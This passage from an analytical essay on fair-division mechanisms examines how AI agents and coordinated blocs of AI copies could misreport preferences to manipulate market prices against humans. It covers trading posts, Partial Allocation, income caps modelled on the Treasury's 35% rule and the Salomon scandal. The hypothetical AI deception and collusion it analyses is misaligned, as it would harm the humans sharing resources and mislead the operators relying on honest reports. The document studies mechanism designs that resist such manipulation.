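A single copy still can't move these prices, so it gains nothing from perfect foresight. The bloc can profit even without perfect foresight by reporting values of about (10, 5.5), which slightly exaggerates its interest in good 2. Its total utility rises from 11.70 to 12.15 if the human wants good 2 and falls to 11.45 if the human wants good 1, so the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. A single AI with half the money and the same uncertainty did best by reporting its values honestly.

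Foresight can be worth more to a small participant in other markets. The 21 students gained something from it, and the only buyer of an unusual good can nearly double its utility if it knows it is the only one. But even with foresight, one participant's lie can raise prices only so far when preferences are linear. A small participant with perfect foresight can therefore seriously harm only a few people, while a large bloc that knows much less can harm everyone whose tastes differ from its own.

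A model that bids for many people has both advantages. If it represents 600 of 1,000 users, it writes 600 of the reports itself and has to forecast only the other 400.

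## Allocation rules that resist price manipulation

An operator can't take away an AI's foresight, but it can choose a rule that makes foresight and size less useful. The simplest such rule divides everything equally and allows no trade. Nobody can manipulate it, nobody envies anyone else, and each party in the running example gets 6.5. An honest participant in an equal-income market never does worse than under the equal split, so any replacement for that market has to beat the equal split too. Hurwicz's result implies that no rule can remove every reason to lie without giving up something else, and the alternatives differ mainly in what they give up.

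### Bidding money instead of reporting tastes

Under the trading-post rule, participants divide their budgets among the goods instead of reporting their preferences. Each participant receives a share of each good in proportion to what they spent on it. If there is one unit of each good, the price of a good is the total that participants spent on it.

Brânzei and colleagues point out that this limits each participant's power over prices, because one participant's bid does not affect where the others have put their money. A participant can therefore change only the prices of goods it spends money on. Under central clearing, where an operator calculates prices from participants' reports, a false report can also change how other participants' money is spent. For instance, when the AI with fixed needs overstated its need for memory, the human's whole budget went to memory as well.

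The difference matters most for strict complements. In the earlier market, ten participants each want a different good but all claim to need the ten goods equally. Under central clearing, Ann gains nothing by being the only one to tell the truth, because everyone's money then moves to her good. At a trading post, the other nine have each put 1 on her good, and their money stays there. If Ann moves her whole budget of 10 to it, she gets 10/19 of it, or 53%, instead of 10%, so the pointless lies don't last.

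Brânzei and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium of the trading post, the geometric mean of utilities is at least half its value in the honest equal-income market. This holds for all concave utilities, as long as at least two participants want each good. For strict complements, the operator can make the loss as small as it likes, whereas under central clearing the loss could reach a factor of N.

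The proof resembles the one for central clearing with linear utilities, which relied on one participant's switch raising prices by at most one budget in total. That limit can fail under central clearing when goods aren't substitutes, because other people may shift their spending toward the goods whose prices rose. At a trading post, other people have already committed their money, so a participant's new bids can raise prices by at most their own budget in total, whatever anyone's preferences are.

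### Skilled bidders and honest ones

Feldman, Lai and Zhang, in *The Proportional-Share Allocation Market for Computational Resources*, analyse two bidders with opposite tastes, as in the running example but with different numbers. In equilibrium, each bidder spends in proportion to their values. The AI spends 7.69 on good 1 and 2.31 on good 2, and the human does the reverse. Each gets 77% of their favourite good and 23% of the other, for a utility of 8.38. This is better than the equal split but worse than the 10 each would get from central clearing with honest reports, because each holds some of a good that the other wants more.

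Suppose the human spends all 10 on good 2, as an honest buyer would in the equal-income market. The AI can then get all of good 1 with a tiny bid and nearly half of good 2 by bidding almost all the rest of its budget on it.

| Rule and behaviour | AI's utility | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Central clearing, both honest | 10 | 10 |
| Central clearing, AI's best lie | 11.05 | 6.5 |
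| Trading post, both bid well | 8.38 | 8.38 |
| Trading post, human bids only on good 2 | almost 11.5 | about 5 |

In the last row, the human falls below the equal split and also envies the AI, whose bundle the human would value at about 8. Under central clearing, neither can happen to a participant who reports truthfully, but a trading post protects participants only if they bid well.

Bidding safely is not very hard, though. Feldman and colleagues note that a participant who knows how much the others have spent on each good can spend in the same proportions and receive 1/N of everything. With linear preferences, the human doesn't need to know this, because spending in proportion to one's own values secures at least the value of an equal split, whatever the others do. In the running example, the most harmful reply to the human's bids of 2.31 and 7.69 is to copy them, which gives each party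 half of both goods and the human a value of 6.5. Software could apply this rule for anyone who can state their values.

It doesn't protect against envy when there are more participants. Suppose the human bids this way against nine copies of the AI, eight of which put all their money on good 2 and one of which puts it all on good 1. The human values their own bundle at 1.44, more than the 1.30 they would get from an equal split. But the copy that bid on good 1 gets 81% of it, which the human would value at 2.44.

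Zhang, in *The efficiency and fairness of a fixed budget resource allocation game*, proved that every Nash equilibrium is 0.828-approximately envy-free (the exact figure is 2√2 − 2), which means that each participant values their own bundle at least 82.8% as much as anyone else's. With two participants, there is no envy in equilibrium, because each gets a bundle worth at least half of the whole stock's value to them. In simulations by Feldman and colleagues, participants valued their own bundles at least 97% as much as anyone else's, and bids settled after about five rounds of bidders adjusting to one another. However, they also give an example with four bidders in which the adjustments cycle forever.

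Bidding very low is risky for the AI here too. If it bids 0.01 on good 1 and the human expects this, the human's best reply is to move just 0.33 to that good. The human then gets 97% of good 1 and a utility of 7.83, while the AI's utility drops from nearly 11.5 to 1.82. An AI facing a human who might respond this way has to pay closer to a fair price for good 1.

A trading post also requires less forecasting than central clearing does. To calculate their best reply, bidders need only a short formula and the total that others have spent on each good. People with ordinary software could therefore do it as well as a superintelligent AI, as long as everyone can see the totals and revise their bids. If everyone bids once and in secret, bidders have to guess the totals, and the AI regains its advantage because it guesses better.

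### Where the trading post fails

When tastes are more extreme, a trading post can have several equilibria, some of them lopsided. Feldman and colleagues show that this happens once each of two bidders with opposite tastes places more than about 85% of total value on their favourite good. Suppose the AI values the goods at (95, 5) and the human at (5, 95), and each has a budget of 10. In one equilibrium, both get a value of 90.5. In another, the human bids nearly everything on good 2, so the AI gets almost all of good 1 for about 2 and spends the other 8 on good 2. The AI then gets 96.9 and the human gets 53.1. This is still more than the 50 the human would get from an equal split, but the human can't do better by changing only their own bids.

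The rule also does little about a buyer with unusual tastes. In the market with a thousand participants where only the AI wants good 1, the AI can win that good with the smallest possible bid and spread the rest of its money over the other 999 goods. This gives it a utility of almost 1.999 without lying, the same as it could get by lying to a central operator. Strictly speaking, such a market has no equilibrium, because the AI can always lower its bid on good 1 a little further. Feldman and colleagues mention a minimum bid or a reserve price as a remedy, but add that somebody then has to decide the right price.

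Feldman and colleagues' bound on total utility looks much worse than the results on envy. With m participants, an equilibrium may achieve only about 1/√m of the greatest possible total. In their example, 100 of 110 participants like all ten goods equally, and the other ten each want a different single good. Giving those ten the goods they want would produce a total utility of 10, but the equilibrium total is below 2. The loss comes from giving all participants equal money rather than from strategic bidding, since an honest equal-income market would divide the goods in the same way.

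### Withholding part of every bundle

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, take a different approach and make honesty the best policy whatever the others report. Their Partial Allocation mechanism has three steps:

1. Compute the equal-income market's division from everyone's reports.
2. For each participant, compute the division that the others would have had without them.
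3. Give each participant only a fraction f of their market bundle, and discard the rest.

With equal budgets, participant i's fraction is

fᵢ = (product of the others' utilities with i present) / (product of the others' utilities with i absent).

The operator withholds a larger share of a participant's bundle the more that participant's presence lowers the others' utility. In the running example, the human has a utility of 10 when both participants are honest. Without the AI, the human would have both goods and a utility of 13. The AI therefore keeps 10/13 of its bundle, or 77% of good 1, and by the same calculation the human keeps 77% of good 2. Each has a utility of 7.69.

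If the AI reports (5, 15), the market division in step 1 is worth 11 to it, as before. But the human's utility in that division is only 6.67, so the AI's fraction drops to 6.67/13, or 51%, and its final utility is 5.64.

When doubling a bundle doubles its utility, a participant's final utility is the fraction f times the utility of their market bundle. This equals the product of everyone's utilities in the market division, divided by an amount that the participant's report can't affect. A self-interested participant therefore wants the division that maximises the product of their true utility and the others' reported utilities. The equal-income market chooses that division if the participant reports honestly, so no lie can improve their outcome. Cole and colleagues compare the discarded goods to a payment, except that nobody receives them.

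Each participant keeps at least 1/e of their market bundle, about 37%, because removing them raises the product of the others' utilities by less than a factor of e. Their removal frees one share of the market, and the others' resulting percentage gains add up to at most 100%. The product grows most when those gains are equal. Cole and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what any rule that always rewards honesty can guarantee. The table compares this limit and the 1/e guarantee with the equal split, as percentages of each participant's utility in the market division.

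| Participants | Equal split guarantees | Partial Allocation guarantees | No such rule can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 38.7% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 36.8% | 50.1% |

With many participants, the mechanism's guarantee is far better than the equal split's. If a thousand people each want a different good, they don't compete with one another, so all the fractions are 1 and each person gets all of the good they want. The equal split would give each of them a thousandth of it.

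The comparison reverses when participants want the same things. If the AI and the human both valued the goods at (10, 3), the market would give each of them 6.5, the same as an equal split. Each one's presence would halve the value the other could get, so the operator would withhold half of each bundle, leaving each with 3.25, less than an equal split would give. Partial Allocation therefore doesn't guarantee honest participants at least the value of an equal split, as central clearing does, although Cole and colleagues show that its outcomes are envy-free for linear preferences and strict complements.

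Discarding goods on this scale is hard to defend, and Brânzei and colleagues consider it impractical in many real settings. The operator can't return the discarded goods to the participants, because they would then have a reason to influence how much is discarded.

Cole and colleagues have a second mechanism, for linear preferences, that wastes much less when every good is in high demand. Their motivating case is the Czechoslovak privatisation of the early 1990s, in which citizens bought booklets of 1,000 vouchers each and bid for shares in 1,491 firms. The mechanism guarantees everyone a share of their market utility that depends on the honest market prices, measured in budgets. To find that share, each good's price is divided by the same price rounded up to a whole number, and the smallest result is the guarantee. If every good costs more than 100 budgets, everyone keeps at least 99% of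 their market utility, but if one good costs only a tenth of a budget, the guarantee falls to 10%. Almost nobody wants a good that cheap, and such goods are also where a lone manipulator has the most to gain under central clearing.

### Prices that ignore one's own report

Participants could also face prices that their own reports don't affect. Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, explain that a rule is strategy-proof, meaning that honesty is always optimal, exactly when each participant in effect chooses from a set of options that doesn't depend on what they report.

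The most direct version calculates each person's prices from everyone else's reports. Ann can't change her own prices, and she gets her favourite affordable bundle by reporting truthfully, so she has no reason to lie. The economists Jackson and Manelli called this a "folk" mechanism because they had heard many people suggest it but could find no reference for it. Córdoba and Hammond add that Hammond had mentioned it in earlier work, at least implicitly.

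Different people now buy at different prices, so nothing ensures that their purchases add up to the available supply. With one AI and one human, demand exceeds supply for both goods. The human's prices come from the AI's report alone, which puts good 1 at 15.38 and good 2 at 4.62. The human's budget of 10 therefore buys 2.17 units of good 2. The AI faces the reverse prices and wants 2.17 units of good 1, but only one unit of each good exists.

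In a large market of small participants, leaving one person's report out of the price calculation hardly changes the result, so everyone faces nearly the same prices and demand nearly matches supply. Kovalenkov's *Simple strategy-proof approximately Walrasian mechanisms* (2002) presents rules under which honesty is always optimal and outcomes in large economies are typically close to market-clearing. According to Córdoba and Hammond, he proved that the folk mechanism's imbalance per person typically vanishes as the economy grows, but he also constructed an example in which the total imbalance becomes arbitrarily large. To cover shortages, he proposes taxing everyone a small fixed share of their goods, which may leave participants slightly worse off than if they had not taken part.

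Córdoba and Hammond's mechanism sets one participant aside to absorb whatever is left over or missing. It divides the other participants into two groups of about equal size, and each group faces prices calculated from the other group's reports. It also charges small fees on trades and adjusts the prices slightly, so both groups will probably leave a little of every good unsold. The chance of failure shrinks somewhat faster than 1/√n as the number of participants, n, grows. Larger fees make failure rarer but move the outcome further from an ordinary market's.

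When the mechanism does fail, something has to give, and Córdoba and Hammond compare three possibilities:

- The balancing participant can cancel all trade. Others may then have a reason to misreport in order to prevent this.
- The balancing participant can refuse to trade while everyone else goes ahead. Demand may then exceed supply, and people who expect rationing may adjust their reports to it.
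- The balancing participant must accept the result, even if it is harmful or physically impossible.

In an equal-income market, the operator could play this part by keeping some of the stock in reserve, but that would leave less to divide.

This approach relies on the excluded reports making little difference, so a large participant undermines it. In the earlier example of nine copies and one human, if the operator leaves out only a copy's own report, the other eight copies' reports still help set that copy's prices, so the copies can lie for one another's benefit. Splitting the market in two doesn't prevent this if there are copies in both halves.

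Suppose instead that the operator recognises the bloc and ignores all nine of its reports when setting the copies' prices. Those prices then depend only on the human's report, and good 1 costs the copies 23.1 per unit. They have 90 to spend and want 3.9 units, but only one is available. The human faces prices based on the copies' reports and buys 43% of good 2, leaving more than half of it unsold. Enlarging the market to 9,000 copies, 1,000 humans and 1,000 units of each good doesn't help, because the bloc then wants 3,900 units of good 1.

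*The Generalized Random Priority Mechanism with Budgets* describes a rule that never allocates more than the available supply. Each participant chooses within a budget and a limit on what is available, neither of which depends on their own report. As the name suggests, the limit reflects a random order of priority. Honest reporting is still optimal, but someone late in the order may find the goods they could afford already gone. If a bloc came first in the example above, it would take all of good 1 and spend its remaining money on good 2.

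### The same bloc under different rules

The market with nine copies and one human is also a test case for the trading post and Partial Allocation. The human bids as well as possible in the trading post and reports honestly under Partial Allocation.

| Rule | Human's utility, copies act separately | Human's utility, copies act together |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Central clearing | 4.33 | 1.30 |
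| Trading post | 4.17 | 1.33 |
| Partial Allocation | 1.68 | 0.57 |

At the trading post, copies that bid separately put most of their money on good 1, and the human gets 42% of good 2. If the copies choose their bids together, they put only about 25 of their 90 on good 1, because the human barely competes for it, and the rest on good 2. Their total utility is then 12.48, close to the 12.61 they could get by lying to a central operator. Making participants pay for moving prices does little to stop a bloc that has 90% of the money and can easily afford it.

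Partial Allocation does worse. When the copies are honest, it discards 61% of the goods, because ten participants with overlapping tastes all reduce what the others can get. The copies' utilities total 4.53, much less than an equal split would give them. A copy acting alone does best by reporting honestly, but the copies can gain by lying together. If three claim to want only good 1 and the other six claim to want only good 2, they appear to compete less with one another, so the operator withholds less of good 1. Their total utility rises to 5.46, while the human's drops to 0.57, less than half the value of an equal split.

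A bloc with a shared goal could do better still by sending one copy and keeping the other eight out of the market. That copy and the human would each get 7.69. Extra copies hurt their own side under this rule, whereas they help it in an ordinary equal-income market.

### Repeated markets with a fixed budget

All these rules divide a stock once, but many resources are divided repeatedly. *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2019) gives the examples of server time for a company's employees, rooms for students and food for food banks. An operator can give each participant an equal budget of artificial money to last for all the rounds. In one common version, the highest bidder in each round gets the resource and pays the bid.

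The guarantees in this literature are relative to a participant's ideal utility, the most they could get from their fair share of the resource. For one of ten equal participants, this means having the resource in the tenth of the rounds when they value it most. Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Online Resource Sharing*, report that earlier work showed how each participant can secure half of this ideal however the others behave, even if all the others act as one bloc. The same guarantee holds under different rules, including one that favours whoever has received the least so far.

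A simple strategy explains where the half comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and ten participants with 100 tokens each, and the human bids 2 tokens in each of the 100 rounds that matter most to them. The other nine have 900 tokens between them, so they can outbid the human in at most 450 rounds, or 45% of the total. If they can't tell which rounds matter to the human, they will block only about 45 of the important ones. That leaves about 55 that the human could win, and the human has enough tokens to win 50 of them, which is half of the 100 important rounds.

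Lin and colleagues obtained the first significant improvement on one half by having participants randomise their bids. Suppose the human draws each bid at random between 0 and 2.41 tokens. The others can afford to bid only about 1 token per round on average, since they pay even in rounds where the human isn't bidding. Against a steady bid of 1, the human wins about 59% of the important rounds and spends almost exactly the whole budget. The others can't do better by varying their bids from round to round.

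Whether this beats the equal split depends on how much the human's needs vary. Taking turns would give the human 100 rounds regardless of need. If the important rounds are worth 10 each and the others 1, those 100 rounds are worth about 190 in total, compared with 1,000 in the ideal case and 500 under even the older guarantee.

In the running example, however, both guarantees are worth less to the human than taking turns. An AI and a human share a resource for 1,000 rounds, with 500 tokens each, and the human values it at 10 in a random half of the rounds and at 3 in the rest. Taking turns is worth 3,250 to the human. The ideal is 5,000, so the guarantees come to 2,500 and about 2,930. The human would be safer bidding 1 token in every round. The AI can't afford to outbid that more than 500 times, so the human wins at least 500 rounds, which are worth 3,250 on average if the AI can't tell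 which rounds the human values at 10.

An AI that can tell important rounds from unimportant ones would leave the human the 500 worst rounds, worth 1,500 in total. The human would do better to bid 2 tokens in each important round and nothing in the others. The AI would have enough tokens to win only half of the important rounds, so the human would get 2,500.

With ten participants, a bloc of nine AIs that knows which 100 rounds matter to the human can defeat both bidding strategies. A single AI with the same knowledge has only 100 tokens, enough to take about half of those rounds from a human who bids 2. The bloc has 900 tokens and needs little more than 200 to take all 100 rounds, or about 240 against random bids. The human can make the important rounds harder to spot by also bidding in others, but must then spend tokens on rounds that are worth less.

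## Limits on size: caps, and counting copies as one

A bloc of nine AIs can defeat even careful bidding by one human because it has nine budgets to spend. An operator can counter this by limiting how much money any one decision-maker controls, without changing how prices form. The US Treasury has long limited the size of bidders in its auctions, and its experience shows what such a limit requires.

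### The Treasury's 35% limit

The Treasury borrows by auctioning bills, notes and bonds. Large bidders name the interest rate, or yield, at which they are willing to lend. The Treasury accepts the lowest yields first, and everyone who bid the highest accepted yield gets the same fraction of the amount they asked for.

In 1991 a scandal led the Treasury to review these auctions with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (1992) explains that no bidder could win more than 35% of an issue. The Treasury had had a limit of this kind since 1962, to keep ownership from becoming too concentrated. In July 1990 it also began to ignore any part of a bid at a single yield that exceeded 35% of the issue, because large bidders had been bidding for far more than they wanted in order to get a larger share.

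Salomon Brothers, a large securities firm, evaded the limit by bidding in its customers' names. In December 1990 it added a false customer bid to its own, which brought its total to 46% of the issue. In February 1991, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund* (1992), Salomon bid for 35% of a $9 billion issue in its own name. It also submitted two bids of the same size in the names of Quantum Fund and Mercury Asset Management, neither of which knew about them. The three bids won 56.7% of the notes. Paul Mozer, who ran Salomon's government trading desk, had a clerk record fictitious sales from the customers to Salomon and stop the usual confirmations from reaching the customers.

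The Treasury nearly discovered this by accident. S.G. Warburg, which belonged to the same group as Mercury, had bid for $100 million of the notes at the same yield. Officials noticed that the two bids together exceeded 35%, but considered only whether the companies were one bidder. In April the Treasury wrote to Mercury that it would treat the whole group as one bidder in future, and sent Mozer a copy. Mozer told Mercury that a clerk had used its name by mistake and asked it to keep the matter confidential. He also admitted the false bid to his supervisor, but Salomon's senior executives did not tell the government for months. Meanwhile, Mozer inflated customers' bids in two more auctions.

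In one of these, in May, Salomon and its customers won 87% of the issue. Other traders complained of a shortage, the SEC and the Justice Department investigated, and in August Salomon admitted the false bids. The SEC later sued Mozer and a colleague over false bids. American Banker reported that these bids totalled more than $15 billion and went back to 1989.

Most of the 87% came from bids that customers had authorised and were within the limit. The Treasury counted each customer separately, so a dealer and its customers could together win nearly a whole issue without anyone lying.

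After the scandal, officials began phoning customers to check large bids. They also required any customer who won more than $500 million through a dealer to confirm the bid in writing, and they planned a computer system to match bids from related companies across dealers.

The Treasury Department, SEC and Federal Reserve Board also describe an evasion that involved no false names. Small investors could buy a limited amount at the average price without naming a yield. Some firms had each of their employees or customers bid for the maximum, and then bought or resold the securities right after the auction. The participants said every bid was authorised and nobody had made an agreement beforehand. AI copies with separate incomes could get around a cap in much the same way.

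### Limiting money instead of goods

An equal-income market needs a limit on the share of the money that one decision-maker controls. The Treasury limits each bidder's share of an issue, but a similar limit on shares of goods would defeat the purpose of an equal-income market. If nobody in the running example could have more than half of any good, the only division that used everything would be the equal split, and all the gain from trade would be lost.

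False names are also worth more in an equal-income market. Salomon had to pay for everything it won through its customers' names, but each extra name that the operator of an equal-income market accepts comes with a free income.

The Treasury hesitated to lower its limit to 25% or 30% because doing so could discourage aggressive bidding and raise the government's borrowing costs. The operator of an equal-income market has no revenue to protect, so it could set a much lower limit. That limit would instead disadvantage participants whose incomes or choice of agent it restricts.

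### Who counts as one bidder

Any such limit needs a definition of common control. The Treasury Department's *Appendix A to Part 356* treats a company and its majority-owned subsidiaries as one bidder. It does the same for a married couple and their children under 21 living in one household, and for any bidders who "intentionally act together".

Ownership matters here mainly as a sign of control. The Treasury Department's *Sale and Issue of Marketable Book-Entry Treasury Bills, Notes, and Bonds* (2005) says that owning more than half of a company implies at least potential control of it. But it exempts companies that an investor owns only for the return, if the investor has no say in their decisions about Treasury securities and meets other conditions.

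For AI, ownership is a poor sign of who controls the bids. One developer may own a model whose copies work for thousands of unrelated customers. A model that anyone can download may have thousands of owners, and its copies might still bid alike. It makes more sense to count bidders by who decides what to report, so nine copies that choose their reports together count as one bidder, whoever owns them.

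The closest precedent for one model bidding for many users is the investment adviser who manages other people's accounts. Under guidance from the Treasury Department (1997), all the competitive bids an adviser controls, and most of the holdings, count together toward the 35% limit. In the guidance's example, an adviser and two of its clients bid for a total of $3 billion of a $10 billion issue. They and a third client, who isn't bidding, already have a combined net position of $0.95 billion in the issue, which counts toward the $3.5 billion limit. The bidders therefore receive only $2.55 billion, and each bidding client gets 15% less than it asked for because the adviser's accounts are counted together.

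Reducing clients' awards in this way would work badly in an equal-income market. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users rely on one model and the limit is 35% of the money. Cutting these users' incomes also shrinks the total, so each income would have to fall to about 36% of normal before the model controlled only 35% of the money. The operator would do better to let the model serve at most 350 users. The other 250 would keep their full incomes but would need a different agent, which might be weaker.

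### Checking identities and detecting coordination

The Treasury's confirmations work because customers are independent of the dealer and can contradict it. Users could likewise confirm that an agent is bidding for them. Asking a copy of an AI whether it is independent is less useful, since a bloc's members would all give whatever answer suited the bloc. The operator would need other evidence, such as who runs each copy, who pays for its hardware and who ends up with its goods. The employee scheme left such evidence, because the same list of names often appeared in successive auctions and the resales followed immediately.

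Detecting coordination is harder when the copies have made no agreement. The Treasury Department lets part of a company bid separately if it exchanges no information about bids with the rest of the company, keeps its own records, and leaves its buying decisions to staff who don't make them for other parts. An operator could impose similar conditions on copies by blocking messages between them and keeping separate logs. But identical systems with the same information might tell the same lie without any contact, and the Treasury's definition covers only people who act together intentionally.

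Similar reports don't prove coordination either. In the market with nine copies and one human, the nine copies all report (10, 3) if they are honest and all report (3, 10) if they coordinate on a lie. To tell the two cases apart, the operator would need to know what the copies really want. It might learn something from how they use the goods, for example if they bid heavily for good 2 and then left it idle.

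The operator could avoid these difficulties by treating all copies of one model as a single participant, whatever their intentions. That rule is easier to enforce, but it merges copies that would have competed with one another and denies a separate income to any copy that has its own claim to one.

### The argument for a single income

The argument that coordinated copies should share one income has four premises:

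1. Equal incomes exist so that no claimant has more purchasing power than another.
2. Copies that choose their reports together spend their incomes as one buyer would.
3. An AI, or whoever runs it, can add copies cheaply.
4. A group that acts as one buyer has only one claim.

If all four are true, paying each of nine coordinated copies an income gives one claimant nine times the human's purchasing power, and each new copy adds to it.

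Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that software can reproduce exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. They warn that this could make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable". Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that a universal basic income would soon require rules on reproduction.

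The fourth premise is the contested one, and it is most plausible when the copies want goods only for a common project. No copy then cares which of them receives a good, so giving them nine incomes counts the same interest nine times. Bostrom and Shulman also observe that copies of an AI may be more alike than one person is at two distant times of life, and nobody thinks a person should receive a separate income for each stage of life. They suggest that closely related copies may have collective rights and responsibilities, and one shared income could be such a right.

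### The argument for an income per copy

The opposing argument is that a copy with its own experiences and interests has its own claim, however closely it works with the others. If nine copies can suffer or flourish, what they receive affects nine lives. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argued that copying a brain creates more experience. Bostrom and Shulman apply this to software and hold that running a conscious program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. They also propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status even if they came into existence differently.

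Human groups don't lose incomes by cooperating. Nine monks who agree about everything and own everything in common would still receive nine incomes. Counting nine copies as one, but not nine monks, would need some justification besides coordination. It could also punish copies for something they did not choose, since nine copies would lose eight incomes if their owner ordered them to coordinate.

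This argument doesn't require any copy to have an unusually strong claim, because nine ordinary claims are enough to justify nine incomes. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticises Shulman and Bostrom for confusing a being that benefits far more than a human from the same resources with a large number of beings whose claims add up.

Under the Treasury's rules, an adviser's competitive bids, which help to set the price, count together toward the 35% limit. But the adviser can also place a small bid at the average price in each client's name, up to the full limit for small investors, so every client keeps a separate entitlement even when one person makes all the decisions.

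Two of the concerns behind giving all copies a single income therefore have narrower remedies. If the concern is that copies coordinate, the operator can try to make them decide separately and let each keep its own income. If it is that copying is cheap, the operator can give incomes only to copies that existed before a certain date, and have later copies share the income of the one they came from. Bostrom and Shulman accept a similar exception to equal treatment, under which society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from making them.

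Neither concern shows that nine existing copies have only one claim. How many claims they have depends on whether they have separate interests. Shulman and Bostrom leave this partly open, because they think it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. The question doesn't arise for agents with no interests of their own, because the incomes belong to their users.

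### Ten incomes or two

The table compares the two choices in the earlier market with nine copies and one human.

| | Ten incomes | Two incomes |
|---|---|---|
| AI side's share of the money | 90% | 50% |
| Human's floor | A tenth of everything, worth 1.30 | Half of everything, worth 6.5 |
| Human's utility, all honest | 4.33 | 10 |
| Human's utility, AI side's best lie | 1.30 | 6.5 |
| Nine copies' total, all honest | 11.70 | 10 |
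| Nine copies' total, best lie | 12.61 | 11.05 |

Here the human does better in the worst case with two incomes than in the best case with ten. But two incomes create a two-party market, in which the AI can take the human's whole gain from trade. The human loses 3.5 from the lie, slightly more than the 3.03 lost with ten incomes.

The copies' total falls by less than a sixth when they share one income, because they don't care much about good 2. But if they are separate claimants, the result is no longer free of envy. With honest reports, each copy gets a ninth of good 1, worth 1.11 to it, while the human gets all of good 2, which the copy would value at 3. With identical tastes the copies would lose more, since each would get an eighteenth of everything instead of a tenth, and the human would get half.

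Merging can also hurt the human, because it ends competition between copies. Suppose the copies value good 2 at only 0.5. If they have nine incomes and decide separately, none gains by lying, and the human gets all of good 2 and a utility of 10. If they share one income and report as one participant, their best lie gains them less than 2% but cuts the human's utility to 6.5. But if they kept nine incomes and coordinated, the human's utility would be only 1.30, so merging protects the human when the copies would otherwise have coordinated.

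With more humans, the operator also has useful options between giving each copy a full income and giving all the copies one income to share. Suppose 1,000 humans and 9,000 copies with the original values divide 1,000 units of each good. If the operator limits the copies to 35% of all the money, they share about 538 incomes.

| Incomes for the 9,000 copies | Each human, all honest | Each human, copies lie together | Each copy, all honest | Each copy, copies lie together |
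|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 4.33 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 538 | 10 | 8.45 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 12.99 | 12.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Giving all the copies a single income to share removes their power over prices completely in this market, but leaves each copy with almost nothing. The 35% limit protects the humans fairly well and lowers each copy's utility by only about a sixth. The loss is this small because the copies mostly want a good that the humans care less about. If everyone had the same tastes, the limit would cut each copy's share of the goods by 61%.

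## Whether a manipulated division without envy is fair

A limit on incomes can shrink a bloc, but an AI with a single income can still take a human's whole gain from trade. In the running example, the AI's best lie cuts the human's utility from 10 to 6.5, the value of an equal split, yet the human envies nobody. The division is also efficient, so it has both properties that Varian's theorem guarantees, even though it results from a false report.

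### The argument from the envy test

Someone who thinks this division is fair could argue from four premises:

1. Everyone had the same income and the same freedom to report whatever they liked.
2. No honest participant envies anyone.
3. A division of unowned goods is fair if it gives no honest participant a reason for envy.
4. Once a division passes that test, it doesn't matter how the prices came about.

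The second premise is true, though it covers only honest participants. Manipulators can envy honest ones. When eight of the nine copies form a bloc, each member gets 1.33 and would prefer the honest ninth copy's bundle, which is worth 1.55. But the members chose to misreport, so their envy gives them little ground for complaint.

The third premise is harder to accept. The running example has a range of efficient divisions without envy, from the one that most favours the AI to its mirror image, which most favours the human. If the absence of envy were enough for fairness, all of these would be equally fair, and there would be no reason to prefer the one where both get 10. Thomson similarly points out that a ranking that only separates divisions with envy from those without it has just two classes, so we learn very little from it.

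Thomson describes a finer measure that he developed with Dimitrios Diamantaras. It is the number by which another participant's bundle must be multiplied for one to like it as much as one's own. In the honest division, this number is 3.3 for both parties. After the AI's best lie, it is 5.7 for the AI and 1 for the human, who is indifferent between the two bundles. Of all the efficient divisions in this example, the honest one makes the lower of the two parties' numbers as high as possible.

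Dworkin would also reject the third premise, because he does not treat the envy test as sufficient for an equal distribution. He treats it as a necessary condition, as Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain.

The fourth premise assumes one side of an older dispute. Varian's *Distributive Justice, Welfare Economics, and the Theory of Fairness* distinguishes theories of justice based on the end state from those based on the procedure. The philosopher Robert Nozick had objected that end-state theories ignore how a distribution came about. The envy test is an end-state test, since it uses only the final bundles and people's true tastes. But a procedural theory would not automatically favor the human, because if the market's rules allow strategic reports, the AI followed them.

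### No envy and equal opportunity

A common justification for the envy test is that it follows from equal opportunity. If everyone chooses from the same options, nobody can prefer what somebody else chose. But a lack of envy doesn't show that people had the same options, because the test compares only the bundles they ended up with.

Varian (1975), in *Two problems in the theory of fairness*, proposed a test of opportunities themselves. As Thomson explains it, the test starts from prices that support an efficient division, at which all participants would willingly buy their own bundles if they had enough money. A participant's opportunities are all bundles that cost no more than their own at those prices. Opportunities are equal only if everyone's bundle costs the same, in which case the division is an honest equal-income outcome.

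The honest division in the running example passes at prices of 10 and 10. The manipulated one fails because, at participants' true values, supporting it requires incomes of 17 and 3. The market with nine coordinated copies also fails, because at the supporting prices each copy's bundle costs 10.78 and the human's costs 3.

With linear preferences, such implied incomes overstate the effect of a lie, so a division can fail this test badly even when the lie shifts almost nothing between the parties. Only honest equal-income outcomes pass the test, so it assumes much of what is in dispute and will not persuade someone who doubts that the human has a claim to that outcome.

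The manipulated division looks equal under a different set of options, the bundles that cost at most 10 at the final prices and contain no more of a good than exists. Each party has the best of these bundles because the division is a constrained Walrasian division. This isn't true in the other examples. In the Cobb-Douglas market, the AI's lie led to prices of 12.5 and 7.5, at which the AI would rather have bought 0.2 units of good 1 and all of good 2. In the market with nine copies, each copy would rather have spent its whole income on good 1.

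Even where the human and the AI have equal options at the final prices, the AI helped to set those prices. A price-taker has to choose from the bundles on its budget line. The AI moved the line to get a bundle it couldn't have afforded at the honest prices, and the new prices left the human worse off.

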